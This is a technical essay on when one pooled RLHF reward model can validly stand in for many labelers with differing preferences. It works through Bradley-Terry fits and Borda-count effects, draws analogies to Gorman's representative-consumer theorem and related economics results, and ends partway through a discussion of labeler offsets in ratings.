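# Conditions under which one pooled reward model can represent many labelers

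## How a pooled reward model is fitted and what would make it valid

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, as a measure of how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model toward the responses people prefer. They fit the reward model to judgments from labelers, people who compare or rate sample responses. Labelers differ in taste and values, but the usual reward model has no input for who made a judgment. It is a pooled reward model, meaning one reward function fitted to all the judgments as if a single person had made them.

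In economics, W. M. Gorman proved a theorem on when a group of consumers can be modeled as a single consumer. The theorem is only an analogy for reward models, because labelers choose between responses and don't spend a budget. Whether pooling is sound depends on how the fit handles disagreement among labelers and on what the people who use the reward model need from it.

### From comparisons to rewards

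*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. Labelers then compare pairs of model responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. Comparing two answers takes less work than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to write down. In PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, one comparison concerns who the South African president is. The labeler preferred a response that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over one that read "Jacob Zuma".

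The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the reward gap, the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

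The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 between r(A) and r(B) gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Beyond that the curve is nearly flat, so a gap of 10 produces almost the same choices as a gap of 5. The gap r(A) − r(B) equals the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate of choosing A, so it can be calculated from p.

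Suppose the data hold many comparisons, numbered by k, each with a prompt xₖ, a chosen response wₖ and a rejected response lₖ. The log-likelihood of a reward function r is

Σₖ log σ(r(xₖ, wₖ) − r(xₖ, lₖ)),

and fitting means searching for the r that makes this sum as large as possible. In practice r is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

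Rewards enter the likelihood only as differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the likelihood. Comparisons within a prompt can therefore identify differences in reward between its responses, but not whether the responses to one prompt are better overall than the responses to another.

Some projects collect numerical ratings instead of comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward fitted to ratings by least squares converges to the average rating of each response. This kind of pooling is simpler, but a labeler's habit of scoring everything high or low affects the ratings, whereas it cancels out in a comparison.

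### Many labelers, one curve

Now let each labeler i have a reward function of their own, rᵢ, and follow the Bradley-Terry model individually. If a randomly drawn labeler judges each pair, then the pooled choice probability is the average of the labelers' own probabilities, which is how Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) set up the problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. With n labelers,

p(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)).

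Developers have little choice but to pool data across labelers, because each labeler provides so little. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that this is fewer than three votes per user on average.

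*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which pooling labelers is exactly right. Every response has one true reward, each labeler adds a personal bias to it, and each labeler always picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the biases on any two responses follows a standard logistic distribution across labelers, the share of labelers who choose A over B is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). All disagreement is then logistic noise around a reward that everyone shares, but the way developers collect comparisons does not ensure that these assumptions hold.

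If labelers instead have different rewards, the average of their logistic curves is generally not the logistic curve of any single reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove this with two labelers and three responses. Labeler 1 assigns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to responses A, B and C, and labeler 2 assigns 1, 2 and 4. The pooled rates are 73.1% for B over A, 80.6% for C over B and 91.7% for C over A. Under a single Bradley-Terry reward, log odds are differences in reward, so the log odds for C over A must equal the log odds for B over A plus those for C over B. Here the last two are 1.00 and 1.42, which sum to 2.42, but the log odds for C over A are 2.40, so no single reward yields all three rates.

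The discrepancy in that example is too small to notice in real data, but it grows when the labelers differ more. If labeler 1 assigns rewards of 0, 4 and 4 to A, B and C, and labeler 2 assigns 0, 0 and 4, the pooled rate is 74.1% both for B over A and for C over B. Adding the log odds of those two rates predicts that C beats A 89.1% of the time. The true rate is 98.2%, because both labelers give C a reward 4 higher than A's.

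This adding-up test applies to any number of responses. A set of log odds fits some Bradley-Terry reward if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of responses, such as A to B to C and back to A (*Attention Limited Reward Learning*, 2026). *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an equivalent condition: each response must have a positive number h such that the odds of A over B equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair in the data. Fang and colleagues give a parameter count that shows how demanding this is. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with a choice rate that could be anything, but a Bradley-Terry reward for ten responses has only nine adjustable gaps.

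### What the pooled fit converges to

Developers fit the model whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward minimizes the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed and predicted choice rates, with each compared pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. KL divergence is a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions.

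Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when every pair of responses appears equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to an alternative drawn from the data. The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates in an equivalent way.

The derivation is short. Write r̂ for the fitted reward. A pair (A, C) contributes to the loss (the negative of the log-likelihood) the amount

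−p(A, C) log σ(r̂(A) − r̂(C)) − (1 − p(A, C)) log(1 − σ(r̂(A) − r̂(C))).

The derivative of this with respect to r̂(A) is σ(r̂(A) − r̂(C)) − p(A, C), the predicted rate minus the observed rate. At the minimum, these derivatives must sum to zero over all the alternatives C that A meets:

Σ_C σ(r̂(A) − r̂(C)) = Σ_C p(A, C).

So the fit matches each response's average win rate, which Procaccia and colleagues state as a separate theorem, but it need not match the win rate on any particular pair. Including A's comparison with itself adds one half to both sides. The left side is then G(r̂(A)), where G(t) = Σ_C σ(t − r̂(C)) and the sum runs over all responses. G is the same function for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher total win rate, which is what the theorem states.

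If one response wins every comparison, its best-fitting reward grows without bound, so theorists usually add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards. The penalty adds another increasing term to G, so the ranking result still holds. The derivation also assumes that each response's reward can be adjusted independently. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and Sun and colleagues note that a typical response appears in just one comparison, so a trained network only approximates the ideal case the theorem describes.

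When all labelers have the same reward, the Borda ranking is the ranking by that reward. When their rewards differ, it can disagree with both majority opinion and average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example in which labelers always pick the response they value more. Six in ten give response A a reward of 10 and the rest give it 0; nine in ten give B a reward of 3 and the rest give it 1; everyone gives C a reward of 2. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, and A has the highest average reward, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B a Borda count of 0.60 compared with 0.57 for A, so the pooled reward model ranks B first.

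The Borda count averages over the alternatives in the data, so it also depends on which alternatives are included. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the labelers give responses A and B rewards of 6 and 1, and the other half give them 3 and 9. With only these two responses, B ranks higher. When the data also include a response C that both groups value at 2, A ranks higher, with a Borda count of 0.62 to B's 0.55, even though C is nobody's favorite and no labeler has changed their opinion of A or B. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding near-copies of existing responses can also shift the fitted reward substantially.

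### Four standards of validity

Whether a pooled reward model is valid depends on which standard it must meet, and there are at least four. The fit standard requires the model to reproduce the pooled choice rate on every pair. The order standard requires it to rank the responses to a prompt correctly. The gap standard also requires it to get the reward gaps right, up to one positive factor common to all of them. The assignment standard requires the fitted reward to stay the same when developers change which labelers judge which pairs.

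Judging whether a pooled reward model is correct requires a target reward. If the labelers share a reward, that reward is the target. Otherwise, the usual target is the average reward, the mean of the labelers' own rewards for a response. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average by noting that adding a constant to all of one labeler's rewards leaves that labeler's comparisons unchanged, so a sensible way of combining labelers should give the same ranking after any such shifts. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the labelers' rewards do so, and equal weights treat people alike. One may still reject the average, for instance because it favors the labelers with the strongest preferences. The order and gap standards would then need another target, but the fit and assignment standards would be unaffected.

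A pooled reward model can fit the votes perfectly and still represent none of the labelers. For example, two groups of equal size might have opposite tastes. Group 1 assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and group 2 assigns 0, 1 and 2. On every pair, the probability of choosing a given response in one group is one minus the probability in the other, so the pooled votes split 50-50. A flat reward, equal for all three responses, fits these votes perfectly. It also satisfies the order and gap standards, since the average reward is flat too. Yet every labeler has a clear favorite, which the flat reward does not reflect. A population that was indifferent among the three responses would produce the same 50-50 split.

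A reward model can fit the pooled choice rates perfectly and still fail the assignment standard badly, as the same two groups show. Suppose that only group 1 judges A against B, only group 2 judges B against C, and both groups judge A against C equally often. Then A beats B 73% of the time, C beats B 73% of the time, and A and C tie. Rewards of 1, 0 and 1 for A, B and C reproduce all three rates exactly and put B last. If the two groups swap the pairs that only they judge, rewards of 0, 1 and 0 fit exactly and put B first. The labelers' opinions are the same in both cases, and no check of the pooled choice rates would reveal a problem in either.

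A pooled reward can fit the data perfectly and still rank responses differently from the average reward, even when labelers judge randomly assigned pairs. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, nine labelers in ten prefer response B to response A by a small gap of 0.5, and the remaining one finds B offensive and prefers A by 10.5. The average reward favors A by 0.6. Yet B gets 56% of the votes, and a pooled reward that puts B ahead by 0.24 fits the data perfectly, as some reward always does when there is only one pair. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so a labeler who detests B is only slightly more likely to vote against it than one who merely dislikes it. Aiyer and Shao make the general point that single votes from many people reveal the average of σ applied to the gap, while the target is the average of the gap itself, and the two can favor different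 responses. Anonymous comparisons cannot in general recover the average reward, however many there are.

Conversely, a pooled reward model that fails a test of fit can still have the right ranking, and even gaps in the right proportion. No single reward can reproduce the pooled choices of the earlier labelers with rewards 0, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 4. Their average reward is 0, 2 and 4. The pooled fit gives two equal gaps of about 1.32, which are the correct gaps multiplied by 0.66, although it predicts 93% for C over A where the true rate is 98%. This result depends on the symmetry of the example and would not hold if the rewards were changed much.

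### Why gaps matter once a policy is trained

What a reward model must get right depends on how its reward is used. Sun and colleagues argue that it need only preserve the correct ranking of responses, because its purpose is to identify the better one. That is right when a developer generates several candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, since any increasing transformation of the reward would leave the same response with the highest value.

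Reinforcement learning usually works differently. The language model in training, called the policy, assigns a probability to each response, and developers train it to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for leaving its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain the reason for the penalty: without it, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit errors in the reward model. With π for the policy and π_ref for the starting model, the objective on a prompt is

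average reward of responses drawn from π − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets how strict the penalty is. The best policy has a known form, from which it follows that for any two responses A and B

π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

The reward gap appears in an exponent. An offset added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels, so it does no harm here that comparisons cannot identify it. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune anyway, so the gap standard allows the gaps to be scaled by a positive factor, as long as it is the same on every prompt. If the fit shrinks the gaps only on contentious prompts, the policy moves too little on those prompts, and no single value of β corrects that.

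Errors in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards change the policy even when the ranking is correct. Suppose labeler 1 assigns rewards of 0, 1 and 1 to responses A, B and C, and labeler 2 assigns 0, 1 and 11. The average rewards are 0, 1 and 6. The pooled fit gives about 0, 0.94 and 1.97, because labeler 2's very strong preference for C affects the fit only slightly more than a firm preference would. The fitted model ranks the responses correctly and reproduces each choice rate to within 1.3 percentage points, an excellent fit by most standards. A policy trained on the average reward, with β = 1 and a starting model that gives the three responses equal probability, would produce C 99% of the time. Trained the same way on the pooled reward, it would produce C 67% of the time, B 24% and A, which both labelers like least, 9%.

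## Gorman's theorem on when many consumers act as one

How much food a consumer buys depends on prices and the consumer's income, so total demand for food generally depends on prices and each consumer's income. If a government taxes one household and gives the money to another, total income stays the same, but total food purchases may change because the two households spend money differently. Many economic models ignore this by using a single representative consumer who receives all the income in the economy and buys everything that households buy. This makes sense only if the division of income does not affect total purchases.

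Simsek (2009), in *14.452 Recitation Notes*, states the requirement exactly. Let xᵢ(p, mᵢ) be the quantities that consumer i buys at prices p with income mᵢ. A representative consumer exists if some single demand function x satisfies

Σᵢ xᵢ(p, mᵢ) = x(p, Σᵢ mᵢ)

for all prices and for every way of dividing the total income. Economists call this exact linear aggregation. G. B. Antonelli had an early version of the answer in 1886, and Gorman gave the best-known one in *Community Preference Fields* (1953). Gorman (1961), in *On a class of preference fields*, then derived the form that consumers' preferences must take. Economists still teach the result: QuantEcon's *New Lecture* (2025) introduces a lesson on it by Humphrey Yang and Thomas Sargent.

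### The Gorman form

An Engel curve plots the quantity of a good that a consumer buys against the consumer's income, at fixed prices. For many consumers to act as one, Gorman's theorem requires all Engel curves to be straight lines and, for each good, the lines of different consumers to have the same slope. The lines may start at different heights, so one consumer may buy more food than another at every income, as long as both would spend an extra dollar the same way.

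Indirect utility is the highest utility that a consumer can reach at given prices and income. Consumers have preferences of the Gorman form if their indirect utilities are

vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ.

The function aᵢ can differ between consumers. The function b, the utility of an extra dollar, has no subscript because it is the same for every consumer. It can change with prices but not with income.

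Roy's identity turns indirect utility into demand. Suppose the price of good j rises by one cent. A consumer who buys xⱼ units would need xⱼ more cents to afford the same purchases, so a small price rise does as much harm as losing that amount of income. The harm from the price rise is −∂v/∂pⱼ per cent, and the harm from losing a cent of income is ∂v/∂m, which gives

xⱼ = −(∂v/∂pⱼ) / (∂v/∂m).

For a consumer with Gorman preferences this becomes

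xⱼᵢ = −(∂aᵢ/∂pⱼ)/b(p) − [(∂b/∂pⱼ)/b(p)] × mᵢ.

The first term is an intercept specific to each consumer. The second is income times a slope that depends only on b, so the slope is the same for every consumer. Total demand is therefore the sum of the intercepts plus the common slope times total income, and it does not depend on how income is divided among consumers. Oyama (2025) points out in *Aggregate Demand* that this is the demand of a single consumer whose indirect utility is Σᵢ aᵢ(p) + b(p)M, where M is total income.

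Two familiar kinds of preferences have this form. With quasi-linear preferences, utility is the quantity of one good plus some function of the others, and a consumer with enough income spends every extra dollar on that one good. Consumers with identical homothetic preferences all buy goods in the same proportions whatever their income, so the intercepts are zero. Simsek adds a case that allows more differences in taste, in which consumers have different basic needs but divide the income left after meeting them in the same way.

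### Two consumers and two goods

Take Ana and Ben, who buy food and clothing at $1 a unit. Ana first buys 20 units of food, which she considers a necessity, and divides the rest of her income equally between food and clothing. Ben first buys 10 units of clothing and then also divides the rest equally. They behave this way if each one's utility is the square root of food times clothing, counting only units beyond the basic need. With p₁ for the price of food and p₂ for the price of clothing, their indirect utilities are

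v_Ana = (m − 20p₁) / (2√(p₁p₂)) and v_Ben = (m − 10p₂) / (2√(p₁p₂)).

Both multiply income by the same b(p) = 1/(2√(p₁p₂)) and differ only in the other term. The first two rows of the table below show the effect of moving $20 from Ana to Ben. The last two rows repeat the transfer, except that Ben now spends 20% of his remaining income on food and 80% on clothing.

| Share of Ben's remaining income spent on food | Incomes of Ana and Ben | Ana's food | Ben's food | Total food | Total clothing |
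|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100, $60 | 60 | 25 | 85 | 75 |
| 50% | $80, $80 | 50 | 35 | 85 | 75 |
| 20% | $100, $60 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| 20% | $80, $80 | 50 | 14 | 64 | 96 |

In the first case, Ana buys 10 fewer units of food and Ben buys 10 more, so the totals stay the same. One consumer with $160, who needed 20 units of food and 10 of clothing and divided the rest equally, would buy the same totals, 85 units of food and 75 of clothing. Ana and Ben have different tastes, and she buys more food than he does at equal incomes, but only their intercepts differ.

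In the second case, Ana and Ben still have straight Engel curves for food, but Ana's has a slope of 0.5 and Ben's a slope of 0.2. When $20 moves from Ana to Ben, she buys 10 fewer units and he buys only 4 more. Total food falls from 70 to 64 while total income stays at $160, so total food demand can't be a function of total income alone.

If Engel curves bend, total demand depends on how income is divided, even when consumers have identical tastes. Suppose two identical consumers each spend four times the square root of their income on food. With $100 each they spend $80 in total, but with $36 and $164 they spend about $75. Straight Engel curves also cannot continue down to zero income. If Ana had less than $20, her demand formula would give a negative amount of clothing, so economists apply the Gorman form only within a range of incomes.

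### When the condition is necessary

The Gorman form is always sufficient. It is also necessary if total demand must depend only on total income, however that income is distributed. Moving a dollar from consumer i to consumer k changes total demand for a good by k's slope minus i's slope. This change must be zero, so the two slopes must be equal at whatever incomes i and k have. Keeping k's income fixed while varying i's shows that i's slope is the same at every income, which makes the curve a straight line. Jamilov (2023), in *Lecture 0*, gives the argument for any number of consumers. Maffezzoli (2015), in *Aggregation*, makes the equivalent point that without Gorman preferences, some redistribution would change total demand.

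The proof relies on being able to move income between any two people. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, regards the resulting condition as extremely implausible and studies what happens when a fixed rule determines each consumer's income from prices and total income. Suppose Ana always receives five eighths of the total and Ben three eighths. Their total demand for food at the prices above is then 8 + 0.3875M, where M is total income, even though their slopes differ. Under a fixed rule, any population's total demand at given prices depends only on total income.

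For a representative consumer to exist, total demand must also respond to price changes as one rational consumer's demand would. Jerison shows that this requires a symmetric matrix. The matrix records how consumers' ways of spending extra money vary together with the quantities they demand, adjusted for how prices affect their incomes. With three or more goods, slight changes in people's preferences destroy the symmetry, so a typical economy has no representative consumer even under a fixed rule.

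Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, lets total demand depend on a representative income level that can change with the income distribution, which permits curved Engel curves and some differences in taste. If that level must be the mean income, Engel curves must again be straight lines. Adding time makes aggregation harder. Koulovatianos (2005), in *Preferences and the Dynamic Representative Consumer*, proves that when consumers discount the future at different rates that don't depend on their choices, a representative consumer exists only if everyone's utility from consumption at each moment is exponential.

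A representative consumer who predicts total demand perfectly can still be a bad guide to welfare. Gorman remarked in 1976 that this figure is "as likely as not to be radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable" (quoted in Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2015, *Revealed Preference and Aggregation*). Jerison constructs a community in which everyone has the same income and the price of one good doubles. To make up for the increase, every actual consumer would need total income to be 56% higher than the representative consumer would. The example is extreme because it includes a good that everyone buys more of when its price rises. Jerison also proves that if people receive fixed shares of total income and buy more of every good as they get richer, the disagreement between the representative and actual consumers must be small for the price changes in typical applications.

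With Gorman preferences, the disagreement cannot arise. The representative's indirect utility is the sum of the consumers' indirect utilities, however income is divided among them, so a change that benefits everyone also benefits the representative. But the sum weights everyone equally. Simsek notes that when intercepts differ, maximizing the sum leads to one efficient choice of what to produce and overlooks others. For example, a planner who cared more about Ana than about Ben would produce more food, and that choice could also be efficient.

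### Household data

Gorman's condition fits data on real households poorly. Lewbel and Pendakur (2009) and Blundell, Chen and Kristensen (2007) found curved Engel curves. To estimate the curves from pooled samples, both groups had to make assumptions about unrecorded differences between households. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *Gorman revisited*, avoided these assumptions by testing the condition directly on purchase data, without estimating any curve.

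Their test belongs to the revealed-preference tradition, which infers what people prefer from what they bought when they could have afforded something else. Let qᵢ(t) be household i's purchases in period t and p(t) the prices it faced. If the household maximizes a utility function with diminishing returns, then there are utility levels uᵢ(t) and positive numbers b(t) such that, for every two periods s and t,

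uᵢ(s) ≤ uᵢ(t) + b(t) × [cost of qᵢ(s) at prices p(t) − cost of qᵢ(t) at prices p(t)].

The bracket is the extra money the household would have needed in period t to buy what it bought in period s. Multiplying by b(t), the utility of an extra dollar in period t, converts the money into utility. Because returns diminish, the product is the most utility the household could have gained. A rational household satisfies these inequalities with some b(t) of its own, but exact linear aggregation requires every household to satisfy them with the same b(t) in each period.

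Two households can each be rational even if no single pair of positive numbers b(1) and b(2) fits both. Suppose that at first-period prices, the first household's second-period purchases cost $10 less than its first-period purchases, and at second-period prices they cost $5 less. Adding its two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −10b(1) + 5b(2), so b(2) must be at least twice b(1). Suppose the second household's second-period purchases cost $5 more than its first-period purchases at first-period prices and $10 more at second-period prices. Then b(2) can be at most half of b(1), which contradicts the first household's requirement.

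In practice, the test can check only this shared term. Cherchye and colleagues prove that a single household's purchases can contradict the straight-line part of the Gorman form only if all prices rise or fall in the same proportion between two periods. Otherwise, any rational household's purchases are consistent with straight Engel curves of some slope. They know of no consumer survey with proportional price changes.

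Cherchye and colleagues applied the test to 342 Spanish couples from a national expenditure survey, all with the husband in full-time work and the wife outside the labor force. The survey recorded each couple's spending on 15 kinds of nondurable goods and services in five periods. When households were tested separately, 326 passed, but those 326 failed when tested together. They then grouped the 326 by age, schooling, household size and number of children, which gave 34 groups with more than one household, and all of these failed too. Finally, ignoring demographics, they searched for the smallest number of groups within which households could share b(t). That number was between 90 and 103, and the largest group they could build had 19 households.

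Failing the test means that exact aggregation is impossible, but the test does not measure how far total demand would move under a realistic redistribution. Errors in the recorded purchases could also cause some failures. Still, even pairs of demographically similar households failed, which is striking because a test on two households over five periods is fairly easy to pass. The households had real differences that matter for aggregation, and the usual background variables did not capture them.

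### Averaging utilities instead of purchases

Gorman's theorem is about demand functions. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, observe that most models with a representative agent start instead from a utility function V(x; a), where x is an outcome and a is a personal trait such as risk aversion or impatience. One agent with a single value of a then represents a population whose members have different values of a. Jackson and Yariv ask when the weighted average of the population's utilities belongs to the same family of functions.

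They first consider private allocations, where each person i receives a separate outcome xᵢ and the representative receives the average. With weights λᵢ that sum to 1, the requirement is

Σᵢ λᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ; ā)

for some trait ā and all possible allocations. They prove that this holds if and only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a) for the agents involved, with the same c for all of them and with h(ā) equal to the weighted average of the h(aᵢ). If V has derivatives, the reason is easy to see. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that person i's marginal utility at xᵢ must equal the representative's marginal utility at the average. Changing the other people's allocations moves the average but leaves xᵢ alone, so the representative's marginal utility has to be the same everywhere. Jackson and Yariv's own proof assumes only that V is continuous.

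This is much stricter than Gorman's condition. It rules out risk aversion and diminishing returns, and it allows the trait a only to raise or lower a person's utility by a constant. In the version where their totals stay at 85 and 75, Ana and Ben satisfy Gorman's condition but fail this one. Gorman needed only their purchases to add up, whereas Jackson and Yariv require the utilities to add up for every allocation, including ones nobody would choose.

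Labelers who judge the same response are closer to Jackson and Yariv's second setting, in which everyone shares one outcome x, such as a public park. The requirement becomes

Σᵢ λᵢ V(x; aᵢ) = V(x; ā) for all x,

and there must be a suitable ā for every possible combination of traits. The theorem assumes that a lies between 0 and 1, that V is continuous, and that for at least one outcome x* utility steadily rises or steadily falls with a. Under these assumptions a representative exists if and only if

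V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x),

where f, g and h are continuous, h steadily rises or falls, and f(x*) is not zero.

The proof relabels people. Instead of describing a person by the trait a, describe them by t, the utility they get from x*. Since that utility rises or falls steadily with a, each t corresponds to exactly one a. Write G(x; t) for the utility that a person with label t gets from x, so that G(x*; t) = t. Applying the requirement at x* shows that the representative's label must be the weighted average of everyone's labels. The requirement at any other x then becomes

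Σᵢ λᵢ G(x; tᵢ) = G(x; Σᵢ λᵢtᵢ).

A continuous function that maps averages to averages in this way is a straight line in t, so G(x; t) = t·f(x) + g(x). Substituting t = h(a) gives the theorem. Conversely, averaging h(a)f(x) + g(x) over people replaces h(a) with the average of the h(aᵢ), and because h is continuous, h(ā) equals that average for some trait ā.

For rewards, g might measure accuracy and f brevity, with labelers differing in how much they care about brevity. Their average reward is then the reward of a labeler who cares about brevity an average amount. The labelers can still disagree about which response is better. If h is positive for some and negative for others, some prefer the shorter of two equally accurate responses and others prefer the longer.

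Many standard utility functions fail even this weaker condition. One example in the paper is the family V(x; a) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), in which a person's relative risk aversion, a measure of reluctance to gamble a given percentage of x, equals a at every x. The average of two of these functions, with a = 0.2 and a = 0.8, is not in the family because its relative risk aversion changes with x, from 0.50 at x = 1 to 0.24 at x = 100.

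When people share an outcome x, their average reward always exists and is a function of x. The theorem only excludes this average from the family, so it can't be described as one more labeler of the same type. This exclusion matters less for reward models, because a large neural network can represent functions of many shapes.

Jackson and Yariv's equation is also stricter than a reward model needs, because comparisons depend only on reward gaps. Suppose each labeler has an ideal response length aᵢ and assigns a reward of −(x − aᵢ)² to a response of length x. These rewards don't satisfy the equation, since their average is −(x − ā)² minus the variance of the ideal lengths, where ā is the mean ideal length. But the variance is the same for every response, so it cancels in every comparison, and a labeler with the mean ideal length represents the group's average reward gaps exactly. This result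 depends on how reward falls with distance from the ideal. If labelers instead lose one point per word of distance, and half want 100 words and half want 300, the average reward is flat from 100 to 300, unlike any single labeler's reward.

### From consumers to labelers

In the analogy with reward models, labelers correspond to consumers and the assignment of labelers to pairs corresponds to the income distribution. Suppose labeler i judges responses A and B mᵢ times and prefers A with probability πᵢ each time. The expected number of votes for A is Σᵢ πᵢmᵢ. Under the assignment standard, this number must depend only on the total number of judgments, whoever makes them. Moving one judgment from labeler i to labeler k changes the expected votes by πₖ − πᵢ, so every labeler must have the same probability of preferring A.

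The probability that a labeler prefers one response to another corresponds to the slope of an Engel curve. Doubling a labeler's judgments doubles the expected votes, so the curve is always a straight line, and the only remaining condition is that all labelers have the same slope. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal probabilities mean equal reward gaps, so labelers' rewards can differ only by a constant for each prompt. If labelers share a reward function but some respond to reward gaps more noisily, their slopes differ, and the expected vote total depends on how judgments are divided among them.

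The condition is stricter for labelers than for consumers because vote counts have no intercept, meaning no part that stays fixed when judgments are reassigned. Ana's need for 20 units of food stays in total demand when some of her money goes to Ben. But when a developer moves a judgment from one labeler to another, the second labeler's opinion replaces the first's in the data. Gorman's consumers can therefore want different things and still act as one, whereas labelers with different reward gaps cannot if developers can assign pairs to anyone.

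Developers can avoid the problem much as Jerison does, by fixing the distribution. If a randomly drawn labeler judges each pair, every labeler has the same expected share of the judgments on every pair, and the pooled choice rates are well defined however much labelers differ. A single reward can produce those rates only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of responses. This rule resembles Jerison's symmetry condition because it always holds with two responses and generally fails with three or more once labelers differ. Even a reward that fits the pooled rates can resemble Jerison's unrepresentative consumer, as did the flat reward that fitted two groups with opposite tastes.

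The analogy between consumers and labelers is weak because labelers have no budgets and face no prices. A consumer who buys more food has to give up some clothing, and the amount given up indicates how much the food is worth to that consumer. A labeler gives up nothing by choosing response A over B, so we can't tell from one vote how strongly the labeler prefers A. The strength of the preference shows only in how consistently the labeler would repeat that choice.

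Labelers' choices are also noisy, and a pooled reward model averages choice probabilities, whereas Jackson and Yariv average utilities. The two labelers in the earlier example assigned rewards of 0, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 4 to three responses. Any two reward functions fit the form h(a)f(x) + g(x), with g as the first labeler's reward and f as the difference between the two. The average of these labelers' rewards therefore fits the same form, but no single Bradley-Terry reward reproduces their pooled choices.

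Apesteguia and Ballester (2016), in *Stochastic Representative Agent*, study noisy choosers directly, and theirs is the closest result in economics to the problem of pooling labelers. They ask when a model of random choice has a representative agent, meaning that the combined choices of people who all follow the model also follow it. They show that the Luce model, in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to a positive weight, has no representative agent. With two options, the Luce model is the Bradley-Terry model. The random utility model does have a representative agent. In this model, a person draws a utility function at random before each choice and picks the option it ranks highest. Choosing a person at random and then drawing one of that person's utility functions is also a random draw of a utility function, so the combined choices follow the same model.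 But this representative agent is a probability distribution over utility functions, and a pooled reward model has to assign each response a single number.

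## Shared rewards with personal offsets and scales

Suppose that labelers agree about which responses are better, but some are more generous than others and some use a wider range of rewards. Labeler i's reward for response y to prompt x is then

rᵢ(x, y) = aᵢ(x) + bᵢ r(x, y), with bᵢ > 0.

All labelers share the reward function r. Labeler i adds the offset aᵢ(x) to the reward for every response to prompt x, so the offset can vary between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. The scale bᵢ stretches or shrinks all of the labeler's reward gaps. With equal scales, the formula resembles Gorman's indirect utility, aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ, in which b(p) is the same for everyone.

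### Offsets cancel in comparisons

When labeler i compares responses A and B to the same prompt, the labeler's reward gap is

[aᵢ(x) + bᵢ r(x, A)] − [aᵢ(x) + bᵢ r(x, B)] = bᵢ[r(x, A) − r(x, B)].

The offset cancels in the difference between two rewards, so if all scales equal 1, every labeler who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers A with the same probability, σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). It then makes no difference who judges which pair, and with enough data, a pooled reward model meets the fit, order, gap and assignment standards. This is true even if one labeler thinks all the responses to a prompt are dreadful and another thinks they are all excellent.

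Offsets also cancel when labelers rank several responses at once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for the Plackett-Luce model, in which a labeler chooses the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its reward. An offset multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which divides out. The paper also proves that such offsets don't change the optimal policy, as the policy formula showed earlier.

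A labeler's offsets cancel only if both responses answer the same prompt. If a labeler compares a response to prompt x with a response to prompt x′, the difference aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′) remains in the reward gap. Scales remain even within a prompt, but a larger scale has the same effect on comparisons as less noise.

### Offsets remain in ratings

A rater is a labeler who gives numerical scores, and each score includes the rater's offset. Suppose two responses to one prompt have true values A = 5 and B = 4. A strict rater subtracts 1 from every score, and a lenient rater adds 1.

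| Who rates what | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater sees A, lenient rater sees B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Both raters see both | 4 and 6 | 3 and 5 | 5 | 4 |

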